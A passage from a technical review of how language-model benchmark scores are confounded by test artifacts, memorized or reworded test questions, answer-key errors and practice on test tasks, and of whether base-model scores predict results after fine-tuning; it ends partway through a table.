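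| Memory of the questions | The score falls on new problems of equal difficulty |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. A lower score on altered questions can also mean that the new versions are harder, and most disputes about these experiments are about whether they are.

### HellaSwag without the question

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the possible endings of each HellaSwag passage without its opening. On average, 68% of the models' choices were the same as with the opening. All ten models picked the correct ending without the opening on 18% of the questions.

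The 68% understates the importance of the openings because it includes wrong choices that stayed wrong. In the same results, removing the openings lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 62% to 47% and OLMo 2 32B's from 87% to 65%. Chance is 25%, so the openings account for 15 of the small model's 37 points above chance and 22 of the large model's 62, and the endings alone account for the rest.

The way HellaSwag was built explains much of this. Its correct endings come from video descriptions and WikiHow articles, but its wrong ones were generated by OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, inspect all 10,042 questions. It found an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85% of them. It also found language errors in the wrong endings of 69% of questions and in the correct endings of 24%. A model that has learned to recognize competent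 prose can rule out many of the wrong endings without reading the opening.

The team ran the same check on two other tests with Gemma 3 12B, and also tried replacing the question with meaningless filler text:

| Test | Chance | Full question | Question removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

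Only the WinoGrande score depends entirely on the question, though the model did not do well on WinoGrande even with the question included. A high PIQA score without the question need not come from flaws in the test, because recognising that one of two methods wouldn't work for any purpose takes some physical knowledge.

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common-sense reasoning but accept that it may still help rank models alongside other tests. A developer comparing two corpora could score both models with and without the openings. If one model leads by just as much without the openings, its corpus has probably made it better at recognizing plausible text rather than at using context.

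### Newly written arithmetic problems

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions may have entered many training corpora. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The team matched the problems to GSM8K by estimated number of steps and size of answer.

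Human annotators also helped test how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, annotators identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k is probably no harder. Two language models that predate GSM8K's likely spread through the web also did about equally well on both sets, but they solve so few problems that this is weak evidence.

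With five solved examples in the prompt, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model whose true accuracy is 60% on both sets, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 3.8 points in 95% of comparisons. The largest drops are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a single model could easily drop 2 or 3 points by chance.

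Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, as expected if they had memorized them (squared rank correlation 0.36). *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap could equally come from imperfect matching or from familiarity with GSM8K's conventions, and that scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. If the matched questions were harder, the strongest models' scores should have fallen too, although scores near the top of the scale would fall less.

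Memorization accounted for a small part of the scores. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. However, 6 points is larger than many of the differences developers are trying to detect when they compare training corpora.

### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead altered existing problems, turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers but the same steps. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that add to the calculation, and another, GSM-NoOp, with a clause meant to be irrelevant. The table gives percentage accuracy with eight solved examples in the prompt.

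| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (base) | 48.0 | 41.1 | 17.4 | 5.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In the published results, several other base models have exactly the same scores as their instruction-tuned versions. This suggests a copying error, so those base-model scores are unreliable.

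New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. They also pointed to the variation between sets of versions, which exceeded 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But each set has only 100 questions. If the model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points.

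*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) raises similar statistical objections. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a problem should get every version right, so any variation is a sign of poor understanding. That standard counts slips in arithmetic as poor understanding, though a model can make them even when its plan is correct.

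Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The generated versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so arithmetic was probably the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

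A non-significant result from 100 templates doesn't prove that a model is unaffected by the changes. The drop in most models' scores isn't strong evidence against them either, because they were all tested on the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the generated versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones.

### What later models do with irrelevant clauses

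GSM-NoOp produced by far the largest drops for strong models. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total, although their size doesn't affect how many kiwis he has.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the new study used a language model to generate 945 clauses meant to be irrelevant. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. A second language model was used to check whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

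The version of GPT-4o was the same one that lost more than 30 points in the original study, so progress in models can't explain the difference. Much of the original drop probably came from models treating an odd detail as a hint. However, a test of 117 questions could miss a small drop, and a different judge passed 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. All three models are assistants with extensive further training, and a base model may still be more easily distracted.

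The extra relevant clauses are a better test of multi-step inference because the correct answer requires more work. On these longer problems, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed at about 94%, while the base model Mistral 7B fell from 41.1% to 5.5%. Two base models with similar GSM8K scores could differ widely on them.

### Wrong reference answers

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer key, and others have no single right answer. If a share $e$ of the questions have wrong keys, and a model gets a share $p$ of the sound questions right and matches the wrong keys with probability $w$, its score is

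$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,p+e\,w$$

A model that always answers correctly has $p=1$ and $w=0$, so it scores $1-e$. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that at least 5% of GSM8K's questions contain a serious error, which would limit such a model to about 95%. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview scored 95.2%, 95.1% and 94.9% on the full test in 2024, so GSM8K had probably stopped separating strong models by then.

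In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 107 of 134 models, including every frontier reasoning model, gave an answer to one ambiguous GSM8K question that didn't match the reading used in the answer key. Gemini marked 1.1% of HellaSwag questions as having the wrong answer labeled best and 8.0% as having several correct answers. If a perfect reader gets half of the questions with several correct answers right, the highest achievable score is again about 95%, close to the 95.6% that people score.

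Errors in the answer key matter little when comparing small base models. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a true gap of 4 points between models scoring around 40% shrinks to about 3.8. When models score close to the maximum, the worse model can get the higher score. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found this risk in ten older test sets, where larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels.

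Corrections don't remove every error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes that two teams each relabelled the same 100 school mathematics questions from MMLU and got slightly different results. Errors from MMLU also persist in MMLU Pro, according to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), so one of Olmo 3's held-out benchmarks shares some faults with a test used during development.

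### How decontamination works, and what it misses

Developers usually remove leaked questions by searching the training text for any run of, say, 13 consecutive words that also appears in the benchmark, then deleting the passages or documents that contain it. For Olmo 3's midtraining data, Ettinger and colleagues checked sequences at regular intervals in each document and tuned a contamination score by inspecting the matches. Their first version failed on the reading test SQuAD because of a processing error.

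Exact copies of test questions are rare in web text. *FLUX* (2026) found matches for nine common tests in 243 of about 62 million documents. MMLU had the most, with 117 documents matching 322 of its questions.

A reworded copy of a test question can escape a search for 13-word matches. Changing every 13th word avoids all such matches, so three changed words can hide a 40-word question. Searching for shorter sequences finds more copies but also flags more unrelated text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that unrelated multiple-choice questions can match just because their options follow the same pattern. In that study, models trained on reworded test questions reached GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

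The same weakness affects attempts to rule out memorization. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* removed all 13-word matches from both the training text and the scored questions, and training on its selected text still led to higher scores than training on random text. Copied questions are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but reworded ones could.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for reworded benchmark questions in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. Every problem in the Python test MBPP had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP result is partly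 to be expected, because the test contains stock exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will include.

The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test built from short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar in topic barely helped. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related detective test did not rise, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test from the start, so a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. These results come from fine-tuning, and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the corpus. They show that a gain on unseen questions from one test can be specific to that test.

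Watching the scores during training won't reliably reveal a leak. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, accidentally trained on the test questions of the science benchmark GPQA because a file was labeled "train". *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports no sudden jump in the GPQA score. Outsiders found the mistake by inspecting the released data.

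Some developers now supplement word matching with other checks. For its post-training data, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined two measures of similarity with a language model that classified each suspected match as a copy, a paraphrase or harmless. The procedure removed 20,671 examples, which made up 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Classifying every document in a pretraining corpus this way would take far more compute.

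### Tracing answers to training documents

Another way to find out where a score comes from is to ask which documents made an answer more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

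$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla f^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the training loss on document $x$, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the overall training loss. A positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. The models saw no solved examples but wrote out their working.

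| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |

The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often showed a method. For slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or a program that applies it for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. Code was overrepresented among the influential documents for mathematics, which fits the large changes in GSM8K scores when developers add code and mathematics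 to a training mixture.

The 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also chose tasks that the models could already do at least 80% of the time, and measured effects on the probability of an answer, not on accuracy. The results make it plausible that a model can learn a method from many documents and apply it to new numbers, but they don't show that models produce every correct GSM8K answer this way.

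### How strongly each benchmark supports a claim about reasoning

These judgements apply to a gain that is too large to be due to chance and comes from a base model. The judgements about ARC and BBH are based on the content of the questions, because none of these studies altered those questions.

| Test | Most likely meaning of a higher score | Support for better multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
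| HellaSwag | Better recognition of plausible text, with some use of context | Very weak |
| PIQA | More everyday knowledge and better recognition of plausible text | Very weak |
| WinoGrande | Better use of the sentence to settle what a word refers to | Weak |
| ARC | More school science knowledge | Weak |
| MMLU | More exam knowledge or, in small models, the ability to answer with letters | Weak outside the mathematics and science subjects |
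| HumanEval and MBPP | Better writing of short, common programs | Moderate, because near-copies are widespread |
| BBH | Better performance on several kinds of puzzle | Moderate |
| GSM8K | Better solving of short arithmetic problems | Fairly strong if the gain also appears on newly written problems |

The first five tests are also the ones small models can make progress on, so the scores that take the least compute to obtain are the least informative about reasoning.

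## Comparisons across published models

The corpus comparisons so far mostly use models with seven billion parameters or fewer, because developers can't afford to repeat larger runs. Published models provide evidence at larger scale, using training recipes that developers chose for finished products. But these models rarely differ only in their data. A newer model may also be larger, trained for longer or designed differently, and any of these differences could raise its scores.

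Many training corpora are also secret. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers don't publish how much their training text overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders can't measure the overlap without access to that text.

### Predicting scores from data and design

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, asked how much better they could predict a model's scores if they knew more than its size and number of training tokens. They collected 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one, they recorded the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in its training data, along with design details such as the number of layers.

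Where developers hadn't published these shares, the team estimated them by having each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, then using a language model to sort the texts into the same categories. For web pages, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual shares in the training data.

The team predicted scores with XGBoost, a program similar to RegMix's LightGBM. They divided the models into three groups and predicted each group's scores with a model trained on the other two. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The simplest method predicts the median score for every model.

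| Test | Median score | Size and tokens | Size, tokens, data and design | Error removed by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 10.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |

On GSM8K, size and training length reduce error by almost ten points, and everything else reduces it by less than one. Training data may still matter substantially, because a category as broad as "web pages" doesn't separate filtered from unfiltered text, a difference that changed MMLU scores by about 25 points in some controlled runs.

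The improvement may also be somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues added features one at a time, each time keeping the one that reduced the error most. Many of the models also belong to families that share one training corpus. If a family has members in both the fitting and the testing groups, the share of code in that corpus can identify the family.

### The estimated effect of code

Apart from measures of scale, the share of code in the training data was one of the most informative features for predicting scores. Liu and colleagues estimated its influence with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features. Above about 20% to 25% code, predicted scores rose for HumanEval and fell for language tests such as HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Liu and colleagues estimated that 15% to 25% code was the best compromise between the two, and that about 8% was best for language tests alone.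 Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has close to 8% code, while Laguna XS.2's has more than 25%.

These results are associations. A Shapley value describes how the predictor uses the code share, not what would happen if a developer added code and changed nothing else. A developer who uses a lot of code probably wants a programming model and may choose the rest of the data accordingly. If code shares rose in the same years as web filters improved, the effect of better filtering could also appear as an effect of code. Developers are also less likely to release models that turned out badly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that causal claims need experiments.

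They ran a small experiment themselves, training 460-million-parameter models on data with different shares of code for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with their estimates, but they measured loss instead of accuracy and stopped each run a tenth of the way through its planned schedule.

Models that used more question words in their generated text also tended to score higher on ARC Challenge and WinoGrande. Some of them, including the Phi and SmolLM families, had trained on synthetic data that probably contained many questions and answers. These models may have had more training in answering questions before they were tested.

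### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this problem. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting documents as questions and answers, or choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores.

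They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare the two groups at equal training computation, they fitted this equation:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training computation, $r$ is chance accuracy and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. For older models, accuracy stays at chance until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises linearly with slope $\alpha$. The newer models' lead at equal computation, $\theta$, was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

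The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead almost disappeared on both tests and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the older models improved much more. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

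To check this explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the newer models' lead by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger old models on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals further on this data removed the lead again.

The newer models' lead also depended on the form of the question. They led on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU in multiple-choice form, but had no significant lead on any of the three in cloze form. Much of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from being better at answering with letters, as it did for the newer of the two OLMo models that Gu and colleagues tested.

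The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 problems can teach a model arithmetic as well as the answer format. If newer models had already learned from similar problems, their higher scores reflected a real ability to solve them, which the older models then gained through fine-tuning. The practice data came to only about 200 million tokens, so the experiment shows that the newer models' lead took little data to acquire, but it doesn't show that they were no better at solving the problems.

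Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that models trained on some "higher quality" corpora, such as DCLM-Baseline, may score well partly because the corpora include practice on tasks like the benchmark's. Their experiments compare published models, so they don't test this directly. A developer could test it by training a model on each of two corpora, fine-tuning both models on the same practice data, and measuring how much of the gap in scores remains.

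Training on practice examples can also make a test usable with smaller models. Among older models, MMLU scores rose above chance at around $10^{22}$ operations of training computation, about the amount used for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After training on 64,000 practice examples, these models' scores rose above chance at about $6\times10^{20}$ operations, closer to the amount used for Pythia's 410-million-parameter model.

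### Practice and leaked questions

Practising a task means training on questions that differ from those in the test, so it can improve a model's answers to questions it has never seen. If test questions and their answers leak into the training data, the model can memorise the answers, but this doesn't help if it has learned them in the wrong format.

The *Marin 32B Retrospective* reports that developers at Marin, an open-source project, accidentally included GSM8K's test questions in the data for the final stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model. With the usual GSM8K prompt, the model then scored about 22 points below the weakest model they compared it with. They attribute the low score to the format of the leaked solutions, which lacked the calculator notes in the usual prompt's examples. Ettinger and colleagues also found a complete leak of GSM8K in their midtraining data, and their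 model scored better after they removed it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

Training a model on a benchmark's task is legitimate if the developer wants the model to be good at that task. But if only one of two models was trained this way, it is misleading for the developer to present its higher score as evidence of better general training text. Publishing the task data used in training would let readers judge whether a comparison is misleading.

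Some training data closely resemble the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues made the TinyMATH dataset by generating 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH. This follows the usual rules, since none of the original questions is a test question. Even so, a gain on MATH from training on these problems is weak evidence of better mathematical ability in general.

### Later studies of equal practice

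Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks that had produced different rankings ranked the models more similarly once every model received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. The study comes from the same research group and measures what models can achieve after adaptation. The researchers still consider direct testing useful for models that people will use as they are.

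In an independent study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH questions varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A developer could therefore change a comparison between models by choosing fine-tuning data that suits one of them better.

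As an alternative, Wang and Heckel propose reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good answers. The model practises first on one solved example, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, it earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the solved example altered the score by less than a point. When the model practised on only half of the questions, it did almost as well on the other half.

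In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. The gap almost disappeared after the models had equal practice. However, models trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, so equal practice doesn't erase every difference. The main comparison uses a base model that already specialised in mathematics, though a few Llama models showed a similar pattern.

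*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that current benchmarks create a competition with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. It also proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates a single equilibrium, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

### Skill profiles and the case of Olmo 3 and Marin

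A single average can hide large differences between published models. These are averages for groups of tests in Olmo 3's evaluation suite, with the held-out benchmark DeepMind Math in the last column:

| Base model | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple-choice | Other multiple-choice | Short answers and continuations | DeepMind Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 29.6 |
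| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 80.3 | 26.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 53.9 | 20.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 89.3 | 68.5 | 40.7 |
| Seed 36B | 15.3 | 54.9 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 31.3 |

Seed 36B has the best code score in the table and gets 85.0% on BBH's puzzles, but only 26.9% on GSM8K. The low GSM8K score is more likely due to trouble with the answer format than to an inability to do school arithmetic.

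Olmo 3 and Marin make a better comparison because they have the same number of parameters, were trained on similar numbers of tokens, and have public training data. They score within 1.5 points of each other on the three groups without mathematics or code, but Olmo 3 leads by 12.6 points in mathematics. A likely cause is its midtraining data. About 19% of the 100 billion tokens were synthetic mathematics, including TinyMATH and an older collection whose makers had judged it by GSM8K scores.

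Ettinger and colleagues show that such data can have a large effect. They midtrained a smaller model on a mixture without mathematics, code or reasoning examples, and it scored 27.5 in mathematics. With the final mixture, it scored 57.3, while its science multiple-choice score hardly changed, from 66.3 to 66.4. A third mixture left out question-answer and instruction data to make room for more mathematics, code and reasoning. This raised the mathematics score to 60.8 but lowered the short-answer score from 73.1 to 65.9.

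However, midtraining doesn't explain the gap between Olmo 3 and Marin, because Olmo 3 was already well ahead in mathematics:

| After this stage | Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | Marin 32B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 48.4 | 25.8 |
| Midtraining | 69.7 | 49.3 |
| Training on long documents | 61.4 | No such stage |

Both models gained more than 20 points in midtraining. The early gap between them may be inflated because Marin had not yet lowered its learning rate, which usually improves scores. Olmo 3 then lost about 8 points while training on long documents, a stage Marin skipped, so the final gap is smaller than Olmo 3's earlier lead.

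Marin's main pretraining mixture was 0.5% text from a dedicated mathematics collection and 2.3% code, compared with 2.6% mathematical web pages and 6.9% code for Olmo 3. But Marin's final stage was ten times as long as Olmo 3's midtraining, and about 15% of it, or about 160 billion tokens, came from mathematical collections, mostly web pages and related code. Over all of training, the two models were trained on roughly similar amounts of text from dedicated mathematical sources, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The kind of mathematics, its timing, the code or something else in the recipe could explain it.

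Marin's developers ran the final stage of training twice from the same checkpoint. The second run raised GSM8K from 54.7% to 69.1% and HumanEval from 29.3% to 42.7%, while HellaSwag changed little. But the developers replaced the leaked mathematics data, added code and improved the shuffling of documents all at once, so even this comparison can't show how much the mathematics data alone affected the scores.

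It is also unclear how general Olmo 3's advantage is. It leads Marin by 11.5 points on GSM8K and by 19.2 on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K's questions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the lead. On DeepMind Math, it leads by only 2.9 points. This could mean that Olmo 3 was trained more on school word problems in particular, but DeepMind Math may also measure something rather different. Gaperon 24B, another open model, scores 28.3 on it to Marin's 26.7, despite averaging only 20.7 on the main mathematics tests. Training Olmo 3 and Marin on the same practice problems before testing them would show how much of the lead remains.

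## Whether base-model scores predict results after further training

Most people use models that developers have trained further, first by supervised fine-tuning on instructions and worked answers, and often then by reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses a corpus by few-shot scores therefore assumes that the corpus that gives the best results before this training will also give the best results after it. In *MergeMix*, for example, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose midtraining mixtures for models with 8 and 16 billion parameters by average benchmark score at that stage.

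### The same tests before and after fine-tuning

Fan, Paparas and colleagues at Google examined this assumption in *The Magic Correlations* (2026). They built nine training mixtures from three web corpora (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM). Each mixture combined one corpus, at 65%, 45% or 25% of the total, with code and reference text. They trained a 240-million-parameter model and a billion-parameter model on each mixture, then fine-tuned all 18 models on the same collection of instructions and responses. They ran 20 multiple-choice tests on every model before and after fine-tuning and, for each test, calculated the correlation between the nine scores before and the nine after.

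| Test | Correlation, 240 million parameters | Correlation, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PIQA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ARC Easy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| SocialIQA | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| WinoGrande | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of $r$ means that the two sets of scores put this share of pairs in the same order:

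$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.59 therefore corresponds to about 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and HellaSwag's 0.99 corresponds to about 95%.

Commonsense and science tests were the most predictable groups for the small models, with average correlations of 0.54 and 0.57. For the larger models, commonsense tests averaged 0.73. Science tests averaged 0.63, the same as tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

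With only nine mixtures, a single correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Nine of the 20 tests pass that threshold at each model size, and chance alone would produce about one, so base-model scores predict later results to some extent. The correlations for individual tests are much less certain. WinoGrande's −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.81 to 0.45, so it doesn't show that mixtures with higher WinoGrande scores before further training score lower afterward. The rise in the mean from 0.49 to 0.59 could also be due to chance.

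Low correlations may just reflect noisy tests. WinoGrande scores, for example, hardly rose above chance in the RegMix experiments. If the scores before and after fine-tuning are both mostly noise, their correlation will be close to zero even if fine-tuning changes nothing. HellaSwag separates mixtures much better, so a high correlation is easier to get.

The high correlations are also limited evidence, because the same tests and likelihood scoring were used before and after further training. They show that a model whose data mixture gave it a good HellaSwag score keeps that score, but not that it writes better answers. The tests did not cover mathematics or code.

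### Tests that compete with each other

Fan and colleagues checked whether data mixtures that raise scores on one test also raise scores on others in the same category. For commonsense tests, the average correlation between tests was negative at both model sizes, so a mixture that did well on one tended to do worse on the others. This is a reason to doubt that HellaSwag can stand in for common sense in general, as developers often assume.

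In the small models, scores on different science tests had an average correlation of 0.24 before fine-tuning, but a model's score on one science test had a correlation of −0.15 with its score on another after fine-tuning. For the billion-parameter models, these correlations were both positive, at 0.50 and 0.25.

FineWeb-Edu's filter involved a similar trade-off between ARC and HellaSwag. A developer can therefore predict a model's later HellaSwag score very accurately and still choose a data mixture that is worse on most other commonsense tests.

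### Fine-tuning for one task at a time

Few-shot scores were much less predictive in a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued training a billion-parameter model in 50 ways, for 100 billion tokens each, varying the data mixtures, filters and training objectives. They then fine-tuned each variant on the training questions of every target test and checked which measures taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs.

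| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense tests | Questions with retrieved passages | Quiz questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot commonsense score | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score with retrieved passages | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot quiz score | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |

The model with the higher few-shot commonsense score also did better on the same tests after fine-tuning only 57% of the time. This result probably differs from Fan and colleagues' because the models were fine-tuned on different kinds of data. Fine-tuning on general instructions may leave a model's answers to HellaSwag mostly unchanged, while fine-tuning on thousands of HellaSwag training questions gives every model the same practice, which can erase a lead that came from familiarity with the task.

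Perplexity predicted results after fine-tuning worse than guessing did, probably because some model variants had learned to fill in missing spans of text instead of predicting the next token. Training this way gives poor next-token predictions but can help with fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence against using perplexity to compare corpora when the training objective stays the same.

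The measures were also more accurate when the models differed more after fine-tuning. The best measures were right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but close to chance for the fifth with the smallest. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all their measures. It was right for about 75% of pairs, and the best model was always among its top seven or eight. A developer can therefore use early measures to make a shortlist, but still has to fine-tune the models on it to find the best one.

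### Reasoning data in pretraining

Few-shot scores can also rank models correctly but badly understate how much they will differ after further training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four eight-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on a trillion tokens each. One was trained without dedicated reasoning data. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the mixture. These came from a large, varied collection for one model, a small collection of long, carefully selected solutions for another, and both collections for the third. The team then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning.

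| Reasoning data in pretraining | Few-shot average | ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and RACE | Average after fine-tuning | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
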